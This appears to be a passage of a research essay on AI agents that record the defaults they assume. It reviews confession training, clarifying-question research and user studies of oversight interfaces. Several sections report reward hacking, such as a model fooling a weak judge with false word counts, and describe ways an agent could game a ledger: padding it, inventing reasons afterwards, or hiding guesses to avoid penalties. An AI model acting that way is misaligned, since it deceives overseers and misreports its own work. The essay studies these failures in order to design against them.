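The weights also determine whether the agent should record a default when it isn't sure the default is material. Suppose it is material with probability p. A true entry earns 1 point with probability p and loses 0.5 otherwise, while leaving it out loses 2 with probability p. The entry is worth including if p − 0.5(1 − p) is greater than −2p, which means p must be above 1/7, or about 14%. If a trivial entry lost 3 points instead of 0.5, the threshold would rise to 50%. A developer could use a low threshold for payments and a higher one for restaurant bookings.

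This reward gives all material defaults equal weight, as recall and precision do. It also gives the agent no reason to pick the most likely reading, since any valid one earns the 3 points. The developer could fix this second problem by sampling the true currency according to how often real suppliers use each one, and scoring the payment against that currency alone.

### Training models to confess

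The main precedent for scoring the ledger separately is OpenAI's *confessions* method. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, records whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. The report's score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

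On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, not only those with a violation. If the model broke instructions in 20% of answers, for example, it would be hiding or overlooking 22% of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might confess even if it could fool the judge. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of passing with a trick. The trick has the higher expected reward. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily verify this. Confessing honestly then has a higher expected reward than lying, as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half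 the time.

In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model on tasks where each sentence had to have a set number of words, using a weak judge that was bad at counting them. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

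The section on ambiguities and judgment calls is close to a ledger, so the method might transfer fairly directly. But OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Silent defaults arise in the same conditions. An agent that never considered dollars has nothing to confess, so the 4.4% could be much too optimistic for defaults.

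Barak and colleagues used a second model to monitor the first. Some of their tests measured whether the monitor could detect that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many of these cases, it did worse with the first model's confession than with its reasoning text. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but not volunteer what people didn't think to ask about. A confession also comes after the answer, which is too late to stop a payment.

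### Training models to explain their answers

Cheah and colleagues tried a reward closer to the test for a faithful entry. They gave a model a question, inserted a word or phrase, and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says this was to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might say that Jordan wanted to take credit. The model then explained its answer, and it earned a reward for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, or for leaving it out if it hadn't.

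They measured the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it. This was close to zero before training. After training, it was 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B when words were inserted. They report 0.66 and 0.61 for inserted opinions, such as "my teacher believes the answer is A". They report the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a mistake.

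The skill carried over to new sets of questions but much less well to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words alone, Llama reached only 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. Before training, the researchers determined which words mattered, and they didn't update this as the models changed, so some of the improvement may not be real.

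For ledgers, this is encouraging evidence that a reward can link what a model discloses to what influenced it. But a ledger also requires an agent to report facts missing from the prompt, such as an unspecified currency, and here the model only had to mention words inserted into it. The training transferred weakly even between two kinds of inserted text, so it is doubtful that it alone would teach an agent to report missing facts.

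### Training models to ask useful questions

After disappointing results with examples, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained the same small model using rewards. They scored its questions in four stages. The first two penalised questions the bug report already answered and questions too similar to others. The third measured how many of the questions the user could answer, and the fourth gave more weight to the kinds of information that had helped agents most in earlier tests. Questions that failed one stage earned nothing from the later ones.

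| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Small model trained on examples | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Small model also trained by reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

On 250 bug reports, the trained model's lead over GPT-5 was only about three bugs. More usefully, it did about as well while asking 41% fewer questions. The success rate fell to 24.4% when the researchers removed the third stage from the reward, and it was 32.0% without the fourth.

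Each stage roughly corresponds to part of keeping a ledger. Asking a question that the report already answers is like recording an assumed currency when the invoice states it, and giving more weight to useful information is like applying the materiality test. But the model asked all its questions before any work began, and a simulated user answered them from the complete report, whereas an agent that keeps a ledger has to notice gaps while it works. Even after training, the model also struggled with gaps that only someone who knew the code well would notice.

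### How an agent could game the reward

An agent trained by reward may find ways to score well without keeping a useful ledger, most obviously by padding it with trivial entries. The penalty for such entries should limit this, but the scorer has to identify which ones are trivial. If the agent discloses a material default that the developer didn't plant, a program that only checks entries against the answer sheet would penalise a good entry. The scorer should therefore recalculate the result with the alternative value before deducting anything.

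Stock phrases such as "standard settings assumed" are an easier way to pad a ledger. Vijayvargiya and colleagues penalised questions that resembled those for other bugs, but this penalty would not suit a ledger, because forty invoices without a currency should produce forty similar entries. It would be better to credit an entry only if it names both the value used and a real alternative. Li and colleagues reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the right answer. A developer could likewise reward an entry according to how much it helps a fixed model predict the agent's payment, in which case "standard settings assumed" would earn very little.

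The agent may also learn to disclose only the kinds of gap that appear in training, as the poor transfer in the experiment with inserted words suggests. To prevent this, developers can vary the gaps, and to check for it, they can keep some kinds, such as missing time zones, for testing. An agent that discloses missing currencies but not missing time zones has learned to look for particular gaps, not for gaps in general. Confession training has an advantage here because, as Barak and colleagues explain, the judge doesn't need to know in advance what the model did wrong. Developers can use it on ordinary training tasks as well as on tasks with planted problems.

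Another risk is that the agent makes its choice first and invents a respectable reason afterwards. A judge that reads only the ledger may reward this. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a model trained to predict the output of tools learned to add assurances of success. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. The software should therefore save each ledger entry before the agent acts, and the scorer should check the value and its source against the action log. On a sample of tasks, the developer can also change the stated source and rerun the agent to see whether its choice changes.

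A badly designed reward could also discourage an agent from looking things up. Suppose the currency is in an older email. An agent that finds it has two defaults left to disclose and gets a total reward of 5, while one that guesses euros without looking and discloses the guess would get 6 if the scorer counted this as a third default. The scorer should give credit only for gaps the agent couldn't have filled by looking. Keeping the rewards separate, as OpenAI does, would also help, because points for the ledger would then not affect how the agent handles the invoice.

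Penalties can also teach an agent to hide its defaults. If a judge gives a payment lower marks because the agent admits that it guessed the currency, the agent can raise its score by guessing without saying so. The agent has the same incentive if a ledger entry leads the overseer to stop the payment and the agent then loses the points for finishing. To prevent this, the developer can hide the ledger from the judge that scores the payment, and give the agent the same credit whether or not the overseer stops the payment. But if the developer later trains the model on users' ratings, and users prefer reports that admit no guesses, the agent may again learn to leave its guesses out.

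## Whether a list of assumptions helps people catch errors

Even a complete and accurate ledger prevents errors only if the overseer notices a wrong assumption and acts on it. The most direct evidence on whether people do this comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper that reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

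The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows a *trace* of its work: the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. A trace differs from an action log because the model writes much of it.

### Defaults that people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and then one of their own. They could watch it work, change its plan or take over the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. The agent got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. It also got 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetizers wrong, but only 1 of 9 pizza orders.

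The agent's most common mistake with the aquarium, made six times, was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

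Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't provide them for both. For everyone else, the researchers counted the agent's defaults as correct because those participants hadn't asked for anything different. They would have counted the non-resident price as correct even for a family in Seattle if nobody objected. The error count therefore leaves out wrong defaults that nobody noticed, which are the ones a ledger is meant to expose.

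This default probably came from the website. Visitors to the aquarium's site have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed that the family couldn't claim it. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. Someone comparing the two trips would have compared a non-resident price for the aquarium with a resident price for the museum.

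Ticket prices at the aquarium also changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed this wanted different solutions, such as using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices, so no single default would have suited all of them.

This study shows that people overlook defaults in a long trace. No participant had a ledger, so the study did not test whether people would notice the same defaults in a short list.

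### Three shorter displays

The researchers then designed three ways to summarize a trace and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. A *flowchart* showed the agent's steps in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, for example, it listed the assumption that the family didn't want to bring guests.

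Of the three displays, the specification is the closest to a ledger. Each participant used every display to judge three finished outputs, two of which were wrong, and could still open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 min 30 s |
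| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8 min 45 s |

Participants using the specification caught the most errors but took over two minutes longer. They also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. They may have caught more errors because they read more of the trace, rather than because of the list itself.

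The results for the specification and the flowchart differ by six judgments, and the two displays were used with different tasks. One wrong output shown with the specification was a claim that no gym near a park in New York offered early classes, and one shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. Many people would probably doubt the claim about the gyms without any help, but the link looks plausible.

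The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. Participants who accepted a wrong output often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not the errors within them. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

### A controlled comparison

In the third study, the researchers compared a copy of the original interface with a new one that combined the specification and the full trace. They recruited 12 new participants. Each person judged four finished outputs in each interface, two of which were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the set of tasks used with each.

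The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and gave a short explanation of each assumption. Clicking an entry's icons showed the relevant step and screenshot. The interface also included highlighted passages, links to the websites and a brief summary of the agent's actions. With either interface, participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could use the web freely. They decided whether the output was correct, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and explained their answer.

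| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small rise in accuracy came from people rejecting fewer correct outputs, not from catching more errors. Working back from the published averages shows that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface. They rejected two correct outputs with the original interface and none with the new one.

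### Hedges' g and samples of 12

*Hedges' g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results spread. This makes it possible to compare an effect in seconds with an effect on a confidence scale. The formula is:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

People who caught an error took an average of 229.63 seconds with the new interface (M₁) and 270.79 seconds with the original (M₂). The pooled standard deviation (s) is about 61.7 seconds. Small samples tend to exaggerate the effect, so the formula includes a correction (J), which is 0.968 for these 26 judgments. This gives g = 0.968 × (229.63 − 270.79) / 61.7 = −0.65.

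By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The intervals are wide because there were so few people. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain in speed. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain.

When 12 people each try both interfaces, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is around 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The standard deviation here is that of the differences between each person's two scores. Detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 240 people. The third study therefore can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy.

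The results for time and confidence are also weak because each covers only some of the judgments. The people who caught errors with one interface weren't necessarily the ones who caught them with the other, and the tasks may have differed too. This undoes much of the balancing in the design. The interval for the confidence result only just excludes zero, and this result is one of several comparisons the researchers made.

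Even so, the confidence result is worrying. With the original interface, people who accepted an output were more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about as confident when the output was right (4.71) as when it was wrong (4.82), so low confidence no longer helped identify errors.

The assumptions may not have caused the rise in confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the trace claimed it was, even if the claim was false. Participants therefore sometimes saw a green tick next to a false statement. The researchers suspect that these ticks raised confidence, but they didn't test the interface without the ticks.

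The study is also not a good test of whether a ledger exposes wrong defaults. The tasks had definite answers, and most of the errors were not wrong defaults. For example, the agent named one member of Apple's board when three met the criteria. Six participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work than in the study. Many participants also did the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

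### Earlier evidence from data analysts

In an earlier, more encouraging study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 analysts at a software company check analyses by an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. They noticed that analysts often found errors faster when the AI had clearly stated its assumptions, citing four participants as examples.

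In one task, an AI had to find which hotels ranked worse this year than in 2021. It took a column headed "2021" for each hotel's rank that year, but the column was only a marker. The AI stated this assumption in its answer, and two analysts spotted the error.

Gu and colleagues didn't control which answers included assumptions, and the tasks in which the AI stated them may also have been easier to check. The researchers report no times that would allow a comparison. Their results are a good reason to run an experiment, but they don't measure whether stating assumptions helps people catch errors.

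*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled test of whether people do better when they can edit the assumptions. Eighteen experienced Python users each worked through six analyses that the AI reliably got wrong. In one, the AI had to find the top-rated Nivea products but overlooked the company's sub-brands.

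Participants did two tasks with each of three systems. The first listed its assumptions as fixed text and then ran the whole analysis. The second let people edit the assumptions for the entire task at the start, and the third let them edit a few at each step.

People felt more in control with both editable systems and found it easier to check the results. But task times and the number of reminders people needed about remaining errors did not differ significantly. In 31 of the 108 tasks, participants said they had finished while at least one problem remained. This happened 13 times with the fixed list, 10 times with the editable list for the whole task and 8 times with the step-by-step version, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

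All three systems listed assumptions, so the study can't show whether having a list is better than having none. Even with a list, participants missed some of the AI's mistakes in more than a quarter of the tasks, although they knew that finding them was their job.

### Letting people edit the entries

An editable ledger would let the office manager change "euros" to "dollars" without writing a new instruction. It might also make people read more critically. A participant in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study said that if they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

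But editing also caused problems. The model sometimes ignored an edit, and changing an early assumption erased any edits the person had made further down. Some participants avoided editing for this reason. In a payment system, an ignored edit would be worse than an entry that can't be edited, because the manager would believe the agent had corrected the currency.

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that editing helps people understand an AI, although the study is about simple prediction rules, not agents. Its 43 participants saw rules for predicting income, house prices or heart disease. One group could only read the rules, a second could rewrite them, and a third could rewrite them with help from an AI.

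Both editing groups became better at predicting what the AI would do. For house prices, people who could only read the rules predicted the AI's output correctly in 61.6% of cases without looking at the rules, while people who rewrote the rules by hand did so in 82.5% of cases. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since the second group was predicting the results of rules they had written themselves.

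Editing the rules also made the AI less accurate on the data it had learned from. Its accuracy was 78.9% with the original rules, 59.8% after people rewrote them by hand and 69.9% when they had AI help. People made the AI agree with the background information they had received, so manual editing raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 71.4% on separate data that matched that information.

Whether a ledger helps would probably depend on what its reader knows. A manager who knows that a supplier bills in dollars can correct the currency, but one who misunderstands a tax rule could replace a correct default with a wrong one. Editing also takes time. Participants spent 7.2 minutes on each set of rules by hand and 3.4 minutes with AI help.

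### Other things that might decide the outcome

**Expertise.** A ledger can only prompt people to use knowledge they already have. Gu and colleagues observed that analysts with more data experience had expectations about the result and looked for ways it could be wrong. People without such experience may not check at all. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people with no training in making charts. Across 60 sessions with ChatGPT, participants tried to verify the data only three times.

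None of these studies tested whether a ledger helps experts more than novices. My best guess is that the benefit depends on knowing the particular case, so an office manager who knows the supplier could do better than an accountant who doesn't.

Two of Lee and colleagues' participants asked ChatGPT how film budgets and earnings had changed over the years. They got almost identical line charts with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other without disclosing it. A ledger entry reading "yearly average" might mean little to a novice, but "yearly average; with totals, the trend reverses" would be much harder to ignore. The researchers recommend disclosing such choices next to the chart, but they didn't test the effect.

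In the Microsoft studies, one participant particularly liked the assumptions because they pointed to other possible choices. None of these experiments compared entries that list alternatives with entries that don't.

**Length and order.** Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that people felt significantly more overwhelmed when they saw all the editable assumptions at once than with the fixed list. In the third Microsoft study, five participants found the amount they had to check overwhelming, and one expected to check only part of a long list of requirements. A participant in the second study suggested putting the most important assumptions first. This seems sensible, but the researchers didn't vary the order or number of entries. An agent that ranks its own entries might also put a default it wrongly rates as safe at the bottom.

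A tidy list of assumptions can give people false reassurance because it looks like proof of careful work. In the third Microsoft study, one participant accepted a result partly because "the assumptions make sense to me as well". Five of Lee and colleagues' participants said that explanations of ChatGPT's choices would make them trust it more, which is good only if the choices are right.

Two people in the third Microsoft study became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions. They might not have noticed a single missing assumption in a longer list, but the researchers never tested this by removing an entry.

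### The experiment still needed

A direct test would use wrong defaults that the researchers know about and compare three conditions: no ledger, a complete ledger and a ledger with one entry missing. It could work as follows:

1. Prepare 24 finished tasks, such as payments that are ready to send, each with four material defaults. In 12 tasks one default is wrong, and in the other 12 all four are right.
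2. Give participants the facts they need to recognise a wrong default, such as a file on each supplier. Nobody can tell that euros are wrong without some way of knowing that the supplier bills in dollars.
3. Show each participant eight tasks in each condition, half of them with a wrong default. Everyone also gets the action log.
4. In the incomplete ledgers, leave out the wrong default if there is one and a correct default otherwise. A missing entry then isn't a clue that the payment is wrong.
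5. Rotate the conditions between participants, so that every task appears equally often in each.
6. Ask participants whether they would approve the payment, which default is wrong if they wouldn't, and how confident they are.

The main scores would be detection, false alarms and time. A detection should count only when the participant identifies which default was wrong, since someone might reject a payment for an unrelated reason. The time score should cover every task, not just those where people caught the error.

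False alarms matter because anyone can catch every error by rejecting every payment. Suppose that with a ledger, people reject 85% of wrong payments instead of 70%, but also reject 40% of correct payments instead of 20%. A standard measure called d′ converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the detection position. Here d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.29, so the ledger would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling correct payments from wrong ones.

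The incomplete ledger is the most important condition, because real ledgers will have gaps. Let c be the detection rate when the ledger includes the wrong default, m the rate when that entry is missing, and n the rate with no ledger. If an agent lists a share r of its wrong defaults, overall detection with its ledgers is rc + (1 − r)m. This beats having no ledger if:

r > (n − m) / (c − m)

With invented rates of 80% for c, 30% for m and 50% for n, ledgers would do more good than harm only if the agent listed more than 40% of its wrong defaults. If a missing entry did no harm, so that m equalled n, even a very incomplete ledger would help. The share of wrong defaults that the agent lists may be lower than its overall ledger recall, because an agent is probably most likely to leave out the defaults it never questioned.

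A study needs about 93 judgments of wrong payments per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing detection rates of 50% and 30% with a significant result. If each participant makes four such judgments, 24 people would be just enough in theory, but 50 would be safer because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Distinguishing 50% from 40% would take about 390 judgments, or nearly 100 people.

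Participants should also work through a series of complete, accurate ledgers before the test begins. Someone seeing a ledger for the first time may check every line, while a manager who has approved two hundred of them probably won't.

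## When to ask, when to state an assumption, and what each costs

An agent that finds a gap in its instructions can choose a default and record it in the ledger, choose one without telling anyone, or stop and ask. The best option depends on how likely the default is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how much of the overseer's time each option takes.

### A cost model for the three policies

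The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. All costs are in the same unit, such as euros.

- p is the chance that the default is wrong.
- L is the loss if it is wrong and nobody notices.
- r is the cost of repairing the mistake if the overseer notices in time.
- d is the chance that the overseer does notice in time, given a ledger entry.
- s is the cost of writing and reading the entry.
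- q is the cost of a question, including the wait for a reply.

Suppose L is 1,000, r is 50, d is 0.5, s is 1 and q is 20.

| Policy | Expected cost | If p is 10% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | pL | 100 | 10 |
| Proceed and state the default | s + p[dr + (1 − d)L] | 53.50 | 6.25 |
| Stop and ask | q | 20 | 20 |

If the agent states a wrong default, the overseer catches it half the time, at a cost of 50, and misses it half the time, at a cost of 1,000, for an average of 525. When the default has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected cost of stating it is 52.50, plus 1 for the ledger entry. Asking is cheapest when the chance of error is 10%, and stating is cheapest when it is 1%.

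Stating an assumption is better than staying silent when pd(L − r) is greater than s, which here means when p is above about 0.2%. Asking is better than stating when p is greater than (q − s) / [dr + (1 − d)L], or about 3.6%. The materiality test is based only on how much a different value would change the result. This model also includes how likely the default is to be wrong, so an agent could reasonably leave out a default that matters a lot but is almost certainly right.

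An agent may need different policies for two gaps in the same invoice. Misreading the amount on the "1.500" invoice would cost the company 1,498.50 euros, while paying in euros instead of dollars would cost about 196 euros. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should ask about the amount if the chance of a mistake is above about 2.5%, but about the currency only if it is above about 15%. But an agent that is already asking about the amount can ask about the currency in the same message with little extra effort.

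### Late entries and long lists

An entry is useful only while the overseer can still act on it. Suppose the agent sends a payment before reporting the default it used, and recovering the money would cost 900 of the 1,000 at stake. If the default has a 10% chance of being wrong, stating it costs 96 on average, barely less than the 100 for silence. At 1%, stating it costs 10.50, more than the 10 for silence, because the overseer spends time reading an entry that can hardly change the outcome. The model leaves out the possibility that the entry might prevent the same mistake on the next invoice.

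A long list can also make an entry less useful. Suppose the agent adds nine trivial entries to the one that matters. Reading all ten costs 10 instead of 1, which raises the expected cost from 53.50 to 62.50 when the chance of error is 10%. If the overseer also starts skimming, and the chance of noticing the mistake falls from 50% to 20%, the expected cost rises to 91, so skimming adds about three times as much as the extra reading time.

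If a default has a 10% chance of being wrong, the overseer would have to catch about 85% of wrong defaults for stating the assumption to match asking. In the third Microsoft study, people using an interface that listed assumptions caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs, though most of those errors weren't wrong defaults.

### What asking recovers in coding tasks

The model also assumes that a question costs 20 and resolves the uncertainty. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured what coding agents gain by asking. GPT-4o shortened 500 real bug reports, mostly by removing details such as code and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the bugs with the full report, with the short report, or with the short report and a simulated user who answered questions from the full report. In the last condition, the prompt required the agent to ask.

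Asking raised the share of bugs fixed by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, fixing 89% as many bugs as it did with the full report, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per bug, and its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six but took about 65 steps whether or not it asked questions. Sonnet 4 got about as much information from fewer questions because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the user didn't know.

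In another test, the agents received a mix of full and short reports and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged them to ask.

| Encouragement to ask | Sonnet 4: short reports it didn't ask about | Sonnet 4: full reports it asked about | Sonnet 3.5: short reports it didn't ask about | Sonnet 3.5: full reports it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
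| Neutral | 44% | 8% | 81% | 0% |
| Moderate | 42% | 10% | 9% | 24% |
| Strong | 18% | 3% | 10% | 36% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 3.5 miss fewer gaps but ask more needless questions. Sonnet 4 improved on both under the strongest prompt, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under the three prompts. These models are old, and newer ones may judge better when to ask.

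A simulated user replies at once and never gets annoyed, so the step counts leave out the person's time, which is probably the main drawback of asking. An office manager might take three hours to answer an email, while the automated check by She and colleagues took about three seconds per case with a fast model.

### Questions that don't settle the matter

An agent can ask a sensible question and still get the answer wrong. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 173 questions about company accounts that each had more than one correct answer. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the part that runs its apps. Before answering, the agents could search the company's filings and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions.

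The best model in the full test gave the answer the user wanted in 28.9% of cases, and the best in a smaller pilot reached 44%. When the researchers told five models which reading the user meant, the models got between 90.2% and 95.4% right, so they could evidently find the figures. They also often asked about the right kind of ambiguity, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning the user's reply into the right answer.

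Requiring more questions lowered scores. GPT-5 scored 20.2% when it could ask freely but 1.5% when it had to go through four rounds of questions. The researchers suggest this is because agents get lost in long conversations.

The test was unusually hard for two reasons. First, it allowed only yes-or-no replies, which at best halve the number of possible readings. Half of the questions had at least four readings, so even a perfect questioner would often need two rounds, whereas a real user could settle the matter with one reply, such as "the whole company". Second, the test excluded any question for which a model reached the intended answer without help in at least two of ten attempts, so guessing almost never worked. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents do on ordinary questions.

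They do show that the cost model underestimates the cost of asking. If a question prevents only a share a of the mistakes, and nobody notices the rest, its expected cost is q + p(1 − a)L. At a 10% error chance, a question that prevents half the mistakes costs 70, compared with 53.50 for stating the default. Asking costs less only if it prevents more than about two thirds of the mistakes. An agent could reduce this risk by recording the reply as it understood it, for example "whole company, as you confirmed", so that the user can spot a misunderstanding.

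### The price of needless questions

Yadav and colleagues' pre-answer check made a small model ask too readily. Prompting the model to compare the question with the data fields cut its wrong answers on the vaguely named figures by about three quarters, but mostly because it asked the user instead of answering.

Many of those questions were justified, since the data often didn't contain what the user wanted. If justified questions and warnings count along with correct answers, the model's appropriate responses rose from 12 to 29 out of 53. A model that always asked would have scored 41. But when the data was clearly labelled, the model often asked needlessly, and the number of wrong answers hardly changed, from 8 to 9.

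To weigh these effects, the researchers combined both kinds of data and gave each policy a penalty of one point per wrong answer and a varying amount per needless question. When a needless question added half a point, the check and a policy of always asking tied at 33 points. When it added a full point, the check scored 46 and doing nothing scored 47. The check therefore had the lowest penalty of the three policies only when a needless question added between half a point and about one point.

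In the illustrative model, a question costs only 2% as much as an unnoticed mistake, so always asking would easily have been the best policy on this test. But about half of the test data was deliberately vague. If only one request in a hundred would go wrong without a question, asking every time would cost 2,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000. An agent therefore needs a way to tell which requests are worth a question.

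### How agents can choose their questions

A single confidence score is a poor guide to when an agent should ask. Confidence may be low because the request is vague or because the task is hard, and the user can usually help only with a vague request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request as separate numbers at every step. The uncertainty score was 0 if the request was complete, 0.5 if at least one detail was left open, and 1 if critical details were missing. The agent had to ask if the score was 0.5 or higher.

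Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. On the household tasks, the models' decisions about when to ask had an average F1 score of 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, the average was 0.46, and GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only one in ten of the vague requests.

Keeping track of the second score may have distracted the agents. Across all the benchmarks, including some without deliberate gaps, average task success was 28.6% with one score and 27.0% with two. A difference this small could be chance. But Matsnev read runs in which only the single-score method had succeeded and found that the agents with two scores had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the task.

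A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. A vague request for a shirt and a vague request for a bank transfer would both trigger a question at a threshold of 0.5, although a mistake with the transfer could cost far more. A request can also be incomplete even when the obvious default is almost always right. If an invoice doesn't state a currency but 99% of a company's suppliers bill in euros, assuming euros has only about a 1% chance of being wrong.

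If an agent estimates the chance of a mistake itself, its estimate will probably be too low. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its actual success rate on all five of Matsnev's benchmarks. In the cost model, an agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 1% will state its default and expect a cost of 6.25. If the true chance is 10%, the expected cost of stating the default is 53.50, compared with 20 for asking.

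Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, chose questions by how much the replies reveal. They trained a small separate model to write questions for an agent, and rewarded each question according to this formula:

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / n

G is a written description of what the user really wants, and n is its length in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. P(G | x) is the probability the model assigns to G given the conversation so far, x. P(G | x, Q, A) is the probability given the question Q and the answer A as well.

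Suppose only the currency is unknown, and the model gives the right one a probability of 50% before asking and 95% afterwards. The difference in logarithms is ln(0.95 / 0.5), about 0.64, before dividing by the length. A question such as "Should I pay this on time?" leaves the probability at 50%, so the reward is zero, the same as for not asking. A question can also lower the probability, which makes the reward negative. The model therefore learns to ask only when the reply is likely to help.

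Across five agents handling retail and airline customer service tasks, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with an average of 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. The change in steps varied widely between agents. Qwen3-32B needed 4.5 fewer, while DeepSeek-R1 needed 4.2 more. With one of the agents, the small model's questions did slightly more harm than good before training, when it asked 4.2 per task. After training, it asked 1.3.

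Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. The success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges add material to the conversation that distracts the agent.

Like Matsnev's threshold, information gain ignores how much a wrong assumption could lose. A reply that settles whether to pay at noon or at 5 pm could remove as much uncertainty as one that settles whether to pay 1,500 or 1.5. An agent that handles money would do better to multiply the expected information gain by the possible loss, but none of these studies tested that.

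### OpenAI's guidance

Developers can also set the policy in the agent's instructions. OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 included a sample prompt for more independent agents. Under this prompt, the agent picks the most reasonable assumption without asking the user to confirm it, continues, and documents the assumption after finishing. The justification is that "you can always adjust later", which works for drafts but fails for actions like payments that have already gone out.

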